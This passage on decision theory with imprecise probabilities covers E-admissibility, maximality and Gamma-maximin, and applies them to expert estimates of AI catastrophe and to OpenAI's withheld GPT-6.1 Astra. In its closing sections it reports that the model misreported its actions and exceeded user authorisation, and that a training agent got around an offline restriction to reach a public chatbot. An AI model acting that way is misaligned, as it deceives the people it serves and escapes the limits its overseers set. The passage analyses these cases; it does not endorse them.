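| T3, which pays 0.01 to use T2 if sunny and T1 if cloudy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert ranks T3 highest, but T3 comes out highest under any average of their priors that gives each expert between a quarter and three quarters of the weight, because averaging makes the allergy and the sun look correlated. A person who follows E-admissibility and chooses T3 therefore has a credal set that contains more than the two experts' priors. Maximality permits T3 whether or not the credal set includes the averages, since neither T1 nor T2 beats it under both experts' priors.

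### What the axioms add

The menu test for a single prior assumes that the person follows E-admissibility. An observer can check this assumption if they know which options the person permits on enough menus. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if a person follows E-admissibility, the options they permit satisfy certain axioms. These include alpha, independence and mixing, from the earlier comparison of the rules across menus, and three further conditions.

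- Removing rejected options from the menu does not make another rejected option permissible.
- A continuity condition prevents certain verdicts from reversing when a sequence of menus approaches a limit.
- Replacing an option with one that pays at least as much in every state does not make a different, rejected option permissible.

Gamma-maximin violates independence and maximality violates mixing, so an observer can use these two conditions to tell which rule someone follows. For instance, someone who permits C from the original menu but not when lotteries are available does not follow E-admissibility.

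Conversely, if a person's verdicts satisfy all the axioms, some set of priors paired with utility functions accounts for them, so the observer does not have to assume in advance that the person has a credal set. But choices depend on the product of probability and utility, and the two can be hard to separate. An owner who is indifferent to paying 5 for the barrier may think a storm has a 5 percent chance and would cost 100, or a 2.5 percent chance and would cost 200. Seidenfeld and colleagues deal with this by assuming a best and a worst prize, each with the same utility in every state. Even then, their axioms allow the utilities of other prizes to vary slightly between states unless a further condition holds.

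De Bock avoids this difficulty by stating all payoffs in utility. As in his work with de Cooman, a person can reject an option without naming a better one, but here some other option must be better by a positive amount. From this he derives conditions that he calls Archimedean. E-admissibility and maximality both satisfy them, and one extra condition distinguishes the two rules.

| Conditions on the choice function | The rule it must follow |
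|---|---|
| Archimedean and mixing | E-admissibility with some set of priors |
| Archimedean and binary | maximality with some set of priors |
| Archimedean, mixing and binary | maximising expected utility under a single prior |

A choice function is binary if it permits an option from a menu exactly when it would permit that option against each rival separately. Maximality is binary, so an observer who knows a maximalist's verdicts on every pair can predict their verdicts on every larger menu. The same prediction can fail under E-admissibility, where the verdicts on every pair drawn from A, B and C are the same whether C pays 0.4 or 0.5, but the verdicts on the full menu differ. De Bock proves that if the set contains more than one prior, the two rules disagree on some finite menu, so a person's verdicts on that menu show which of the two they follow.

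### Working from a few rejections

No observer has a person's complete choice function. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) shows how to infer further rejections from a few known ones. If a person rejects an option, then under each prior in the credal set, some option left on the menu must be better, though which one may vary with the prior. The observer keeps every prior that meets this condition for all the known rejections, and predicts that the person will reject an option from a new menu only if it is optimal under none of those priors.

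Their example has three states and four rejections. Each option is written as a list of its payoffs in the three states.

| Rejected option | Options left on the menu | What the rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, −2) | $p_1 > p_3$ |
| (0, 3, −11) | (−1, 2, −2) | $p_3 > 0.1$ |
| (0, −7, −1) | (−1, 2, −2) | $p_2 > 0.1$ |
| (−1, 2, −2) | (2, 5, −9) and (0, −2, −1) | $p_3 < 0.3$ or $p_2 < 0.2$ |

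The new menu contains (1, −3, 1), (1, 1, −2) and a sure payment of 0. Their expected utilities are $1 - 4p_2$, $1 - 3p_3$ and 0. The sure payment is best only if $p_2$ is at least 1/4 and $p_3$ is at least 1/3, and the last row of the table excludes that combination. So the observer can predict that the person will reject the sure payment, even though they have never seen this menu before. The other two options each have a supporting prior among those that remain, such as (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) for the first and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the second. (The paper's closing line wrongly lists the sure payment among the permitted options and leaves out (1, 1, −2).)

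The prediction is deliberately cautious because the person's own credal set may be smaller than the set of priors the observer has kept. If it is, they might also reject one of the other two options.

Because the last row contains an "or", the remaining priors do not form a convex set. Both (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) fit the record, but their average does not. If the observer also assumes that the person's credal set is convex, it can contain either of these priors but not both. The linear programs of Utkin and Augustin and of Kikuti's group start from comparisons between pairs of options, which always leave a convex set of priors.

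To test an option, the method picks one possible better option for each rejection and runs a linear program. It repeats this with other combinations of picks until it finds a supporting prior or has tried them all. The example needs at most two programs per option, because only the last rejection has more than one possible better option. Ten rejections with three possible better options each could need 59,049 programs per option. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, extends partial records using only general coherence conditions on choice functions, without assuming E-admissibility.

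### Asking for the probabilities

An observer could also ask for a probability and use a scoring rule to reward accuracy. Under a common rule, the Brier score, a person who announces $r$ loses $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it does not. The best announcement under a prior $p$ is $p$. Someone who follows E-admissibility may therefore announce any probability in their range, and the observer learns only that the range contains that value.

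Someone who follows Gamma-maximin announces the value in their range closest to 0.5. With a range of 1 to 20 percent, they announce 20 percent. This is because, for any announcement $r$ below 0.5, the expected loss is greatest at the top of the range, where it equals $r^2 + 0.2(1 - 2r)$, which is smallest at $r = 0.2$. They would also announce 20 percent with a range of 15 to 20 percent. The two ranges can't be told apart from a single number, so recent work has tried to reward more informative reports. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) generalises scoring rules to forecasts that are credal sets, adapting the rules to account for every distribution in the set.

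## What do decisions about AI catastrophe reveal about a probability range?

An observer who cannot ask people for their credal sets has to infer them from their choices. The usual method is to assume that a person maximises expected utility, then look for the probabilities that would make their choice best. If the person follows Gamma-maximin or maximality instead, this method can produce a probability outside their range.

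### Three threats and a budget for one programme

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. An official expects exactly one serious threat from AI in the coming decade: a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic, or a loss of human control over AI systems. The budget covers one programme.

| Programme | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, cyber defence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
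| g, pandemic defence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h, general emergency capacity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The official gives loss of control a probability $q$ between 1 and 5 percent. A share $r$ of the remaining probability, between 25 and 75 percent of it, goes to the cyberattack, and the rest goes to the pandemic. These limits define a closed, convex credal set.

| Programme | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
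|---|---|---|---|
| f | $r(1-q)$ | 0.2375 | 0.7425 |
| g | $(1-r)(1-q)$ | 0.2375 | 0.7425 |
| h | $0.4 + 0.6q$ | 0.406 | 0.430 |

Gamma-maximin picks h, which has by far the highest lower expectation.

Maximality permits h because neither f nor g is better than it under every prior. The value of h is always at least 0.406, but f is worth less than 0.25 when $r$ is 25 percent, and g is worth less than 0.25 when $r$ is 75 percent.

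E-admissibility forbids h. Either $r$ or $1-r$ must be at least a half, so the better of f and g is always worth at least $0.5(1-q)$. For h to be best, it has to match that:

$$0.4 + 0.6q \ge 0.5(1-q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1.1q \ge 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%$$

The official's range stops at 5 percent, where h still falls short of the better rival by at least 0.045.

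An observer who sees the official fund h and assumes the official maximizes expected utility will conclude that the official considers loss of control at least 9.1 percent likely. But its probability is 5 percent or less under every prior in the official's set. The 9.1 percent minimum applies when a cyberattack and a pandemic are equally probable. If the observer also believes that the official considers a cyberattack three times as probable as a pandemic, the minimum rises to 25.9 percent.

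The observer cannot detect the mistake from the choice itself, because funding h looks like an ordinary choice by someone who worries more about loss of control. When someone takes option C, no prior fits the choice, so the observer can tell that an assumption is wrong. The case of h needs three states, because with two states and a finite menu, an option that is best only under excluded priors is never maximal.

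An observer who doesn't know which of the three rules the official follows can still draw a weaker conclusion. If every prior puts loss of control below 1/11, then h does as well as f only under priors that make a cyberattack less probable than a pandemic, and as well as g only under priors that make a cyberattack more probable. So either some prior in the set gives loss of control at least 1/11, or the priors disagree about which of the other two threats is more probable, but the observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

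The observer's figure also depends heavily on the payoffs and the menu.

| Change to the case | Lowest $q$ at which h is best |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| h pays 0.45 against a cyberattack or a pandemic | 4.8% |
| h pays 0.3 against a cyberattack or a pandemic | 16.7% |
| Meeting a loss of control is worth 10 instead of 1 | 1.0% |
| There is also a 50 percent chance of no threat, with equal payoffs for all programmes | 4.5% |
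| g is not available | 0% |

When g is not available, h is better than f even if loss of control is impossible, as long as the probability of a cyberattack is at most 40 percent. We then can't infer anything about the probability of loss of control from the official's choice. If the official could toss a fair coin to decide between f and g, the toss would be worth between 0.475 and 0.495, and all three rules would reject h.

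### Why the states have to be threats

The calculation uses the same prior for all three programmes, so it assumes act-state independence. The official can satisfy this assumption by defining the states as threats whose occurrence doesn't depend on which programme is funded. Defining them as outcomes instead leads to absurd advice. Suppose emergency capacity reduces value by 0.05 and avoiding a catastrophe adds 1.

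| Option | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Build emergency capacity | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Spend nothing | 0 | 1 |

Spending nothing is better by 0.05 in both columns, and therefore under every prior, so all three rules rule out the spending. The same table would rule out any safeguard that costs anything. It wrongly uses one probability of catastrophe for both rows, when the capacity is meant to change that probability. If the capacity cuts the probability from 20 to 5 percent, building it is worth 0.90 and spending nothing is worth 0.80.

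A single prior gives the same answer when the states are redescribed. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a threat that emergency staff could stop, a 5 percent chance of an unstoppable one, and an 80 percent chance of no threat. The capacity then has utilities of 0.95, −0.05 and 0.95 in these states, while spending nothing has utilities of 0, 0 and 1. The expected utilities are again 0.90 and 0.80.

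Some policies also affect which threats arise. A company that delays a model may change whether a dangerous system exists, and emergency capacity might encourage developers to take more risks. The states then have to describe what would happen under each option. "This model would cause serious harm if the company released it" is a suitable state because it can be true or false whatever the company decides.

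Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are about outcomes, so they already include the forecaster's guess about policy. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe at 20 percent without strong safeguards and at 2 percent with them, and thinks the safeguards are 90 percent likely to be adopted. The forecaster will announce 3.8 percent. Someone deciding whether to adopt the safeguards needs to know the difference of 18 percentage points, which can't be worked out from the announced figure alone. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* makes the similar point that some optimistic forecasts must already allow for the possibility that governments will ban or restrict the technology.

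One recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did ask about different policies separately. Its panel of 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. If things continued as usual, they gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With cost-effective safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent. This definition of catastrophe is much broader than human extinction, so these figures are not comparable with most of those below.

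### What surveys and researchers report

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts released it in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. In the survey's general question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and mentions no policy.

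Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. In 2023 the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 25 percent chance. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

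In the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on how the question was worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered an adapted version that asked about "unimpeded" AI development, and their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. The added word may account for some of the difference from the researchers' 5 percent in 2023, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and more than two years had passed.

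The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published lower figures from a forecasting tournament in 2023. IDM gives the result as a nearly 3 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. But subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) differed by about a factor of ten on existential risk (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*), so no single figure can represent both groups.

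Several researchers gave their own figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports the figure that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gave in a BBC interview. The three professors in the table are mathematicians at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, who took part in a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*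 gives the poll's definition.

| Who | Probability | Of what | By when | Policy assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | human extinction from AI | within a decade | none stated |
| Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans | within a decade | none stated |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | no deadline stated | none stated |
| Williams (reportedly) | 70% | human extinction | within three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
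| Three Chalmers professors | 60–80% | extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future | before 2050 | none stated |

The 10 percent figures refer to different events. Anyone who puts extinction within a decade at 10 percent should put extinction or disempowerment at any time at 10 percent or higher, perhaps much higher. The median respondent to AI Impacts gave 10 percent for the broader event with no deadline, and could consistently think extinction within a decade very unlikely. Williams's 70 percent is conditional, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is overall. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, his overall probability would have to be at least 35 percent.

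Older lists are harder to compare because they leave out much of this detail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives ranges of 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 10 to 25 percent for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 30 percent for Elon Musk. Its other figures run from less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that the people listed may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. It lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This can't be compared with the 46 percent to show how far his view has moved, because it concerns a different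 event and a shorter period.

### Disagreement is not indecision

In 2023, researchers' answers to the AI Impacts question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. This spread differs from a credal set, which represents one person's beliefs even though it is usually compared to a committee. A group of researchers can disagree widely even if each of them has a single, exact probability.

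Disagreement among researchers who each hold an exact probability affects decisions differently from one person's probability range. A quarter of the answers in the December 2024 survey were at or below 1 percent, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter were at or above 25 percent, according to Hanania. Suppose three researchers with exact probabilities of 1, 10 and 25 percent are offered a safeguard that costs 5 percent of the loss it would prevent. Each has a definite choice, since the researcher at 1 percent should decline it and the other two should pay for it. A person with a credal set from 1 to 25 percent may do either under E-admissibility, but must pay for it under Gamma-maximin.

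Someone could still adopt the experts' spread as their own credal set, perhaps because they see no way to judge which experts are more reliable. That choice needs its own justification. They might have grounds to reject some of the answers, or think that all the experts share a blind spot and that the range should extend beyond their answers. Part of the spread also comes from people interpreting the question differently, which is no reason to be uncertain about a particular event. And if they adopted a range from 0 to 100 percent, ordinary evidence could not narrow it.

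Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement gives little reason to narrow a credal set.

Hanania takes the researchers' answers as evidence that the field can't agree on anything. One reply on the same page is that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance call for much the same policy. This is true for some policies. Two people with those probabilities will both pay for a safeguard that costs 1 percent of the loss it prevents, and both will decline one that costs 20 percent. They will disagree if it costs between 2 and 17 percent. When both would make the same decision, we learn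 little from it about which probability the decision-maker holds.

### What a stated range could mean

One person's range is closer to a credal set than the spread of answers in a survey is. But Amodei's 10 to 25 percent might reflect a probability that is either imprecise or indeterminate, in Levi's terms, or it might combine answers he gave on different occasions, perhaps to different questions.

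Levi's distinction matters for the official's choice of h, as it did for C. If the official has a single prior within the range, h is certainly a mistake, but if the official's probabilities are indeterminate, a defender of Gamma-maximin can recommend h.

Some of the recent statements sound more like indeterminacy. Hinton said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk and then called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate". Taken literally, this leaves room for other figures he would also find reasonable. A television interview is weak evidence of his beliefs, though, and he may have meant only that 10 percent was a rough guess. In the Nordic poll, one group of respondents said there was too little knowledge to make an estimate. They might have very wide credal sets or just not want to give a number.

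Asking for an interval doesn't necessarily reveal whether someone has a single probability or a set of them. Kauk asked each model for a probability and for two bounds that it was 90 percent confident the probability lay between. This treats the probability as an unknown quantity, as on Levi's "black box" reading. A person with indeterminate probabilities could not answer the question as it stands, since they do not think there is a correct figure for the interval to contain. Even if a person had one hidden probability, the bounds would not be the ends of a credal set, because they would leave a 10 percent chance that the probability lay outside them.

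*The AI Risk Spectrum* defends subjective estimates on practical grounds. Nobody has access to an objective probability of AI catastrophe, but governments and companies still have to set priorities, and experts' estimates can help them. This is a good objection to people who refuse to give any estimate, but it has less force against someone who states a range. If the range is 10 to 25 percent, every prior in the set favours paying for a safeguard that costs less than 10 percent of the loss it would prevent. The range fails to settle the choice only when the safeguard costs between 10 and 25 percent of that loss.

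Fixed risk limits are harder to apply to a range. IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would normally require action. A regulator with a range of 5 to 15 percent has to decide whether the limit applies to the top or the bottom. Action is required only if it applies to the top, and the regulator makes that choice without further evidence about AI.

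### OpenAI withholds a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did not always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Because OpenAI withheld the model over safety, one might try to infer from the decision how probable it thought serious harm was.

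That calculation depends on the full menu of options, which included more than releasing this model or selling nothing. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range the week before, and that a spokesperson said more would follow soon. OpenAI could presumably also have delayed the launch, limited it to a few customers, or trained the model further. The more attractive these alternatives were, the less OpenAI gave up by not releasing this model in October.

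It also needs the cost of cancelling the launch. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* describes GPT-6.1 Astra as better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual conference for developers, customers for whom it competes with Anthropic. Outsiders can only guess what the launch would have been worth to the company.

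The harm at stake is even less clear. The test results point to users whose AI agents take actions the users never approved and then misreport them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Such harm could range from lost files to a serious security breach, and the company did not mention human extinction in its stated reasons.

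OpenAI had other reasons to withhold the model. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company was under heavy scrutiny. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed calls for slower AI development. Its spokesperson linked the decision to public confidence and said the company would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. A launch that went badly at that time could have damaged OpenAI considerably, even if the model harmed nobody.

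### The bound that survives

Suppose OpenAI chose as one person would, with a credal set. Let $p$ be the probability that the model would cause serious harm if OpenAI released it, and $L$ the loss from that harm. Let $c$ be the cost of withholding the model, and $b$ any benefit of withholding it that does not depend on whether it would have caused harm, such as a better reputation. Then withholding has an expected utility of $b - c$ and releasing has an expected utility of $-pL$. If $u$ is the highest value of $p$ in the credal set, withholding can be maximal only if

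$$u \ge \frac{c - b}{L}$$

This is the homeowner's threshold for the storm barrier, with the value of the other motives subtracted from the price. It applies under all three rules, since each permits only maximal options. Because maximality compares options in pairs, the observer needs to know only that OpenAI could have released the model, not every option it had.

Some invented figures show how weak the bound can be. They measure everything in units of the cost of withholding, so $c$ is 1.

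| Benefit of withholding, $b$ | Loss from serious harm, $L$ | What the choice shows about $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | at least 5% |
| 0.8 | 20 | at least 1% |
| 0 | 1,000 | at least 0.1% |
| 1 or more | any | nothing |

An observer who is unsure of these quantities should use the lowest plausible cost and the highest plausible benefit and loss, so that the bound holds for all plausible values. If the cost is at least 1, the benefit at most 0.5 and the loss at most 100, then some prior in the set gives serious harm a probability of at least 0.5 percent. The observer can't infer an upper limit on $u$ from the choice, or anything about the bottom of the range.

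The minimum probability of serious harm also doesn't carry over to extinction, which is much less probable and could fall below it. If the loss includes both, ordinary harm to customers might justify withholding the model even if OpenAI gave extinction zero probability.

The withheld Astra model and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier that month, are different systems with different test results, so the two decisions give bounds on two separate probabilities. An observer should not combine these decisions in the way that they can combine the homeowner's choices at two prices.

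OpenAI's pause in training is even harder to interpret. On 20 September an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. A pause costs less than abandoning a model, and it gives the company time to learn what went wrong. Someone with a single, low probability of serious harm might pause to get that information, so anyone calculating a bound on the probability has to first subtract the value of what the company expected to learn from the cost of the pause.

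### Decisions by a standard or by a group

The bound assumes that OpenAI compared expected utilities in some form, but it may not have. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. A company can set a standard in advance and withhold any model that fails it, without estimating the probability of harm each time. The decision would then show that the model's results fell below the standard. The company would have made any judgement about probability when it set the standard, perhaps months earlier and for a wide range of models.

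Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up. If the standard requires a minimum level of safety whatever a model's other merits, OpenAI would not have released the model however useful it was, and the observer can't infer from the choice how much usefulness OpenAI would give up for more safety.

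Companies and governments are also groups, and a group need not have a credal set, but part of the bound still holds. If everyone with a say had thought releasing the model was better than withholding it, OpenAI would presumably have released it. So at least one of them probably gave serious harm a probability of $(c-b)/L$ or more, using their own estimates of the costs and stakes, though it could have been just one cautious person with a veto.

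A compromise can mislead an observer as badly as Gamma-maximin does. In a variant of the first example, two directors, instead of one official, must agree on a programme. Each has a single prior and maximises expected utility, and both give loss of control a probability of 3 percent. One thinks a cyberattack is three times as probable as a pandemic, and the other thinks the reverse.

| Programme | Expected utility for the first director | Expected utility for the second director |
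|---|---|---|
| f, cyber defence | 0.7275 | 0.2425 |
| g, pandemic defence | 0.2425 | 0.7275 |
| h, emergency capacity | 0.418 | 0.418 |

Each director wants their own programme most and the other's least, so they settle on h. An observer who treats them as one person maximising expected utility will again conclude that they put the probability of loss of control at 9.1 percent or more, three times the figure both directors agree on. Tossing a coin between f and g would have been worth 0.485 to each of them, but they may find a compromise easier to defend.
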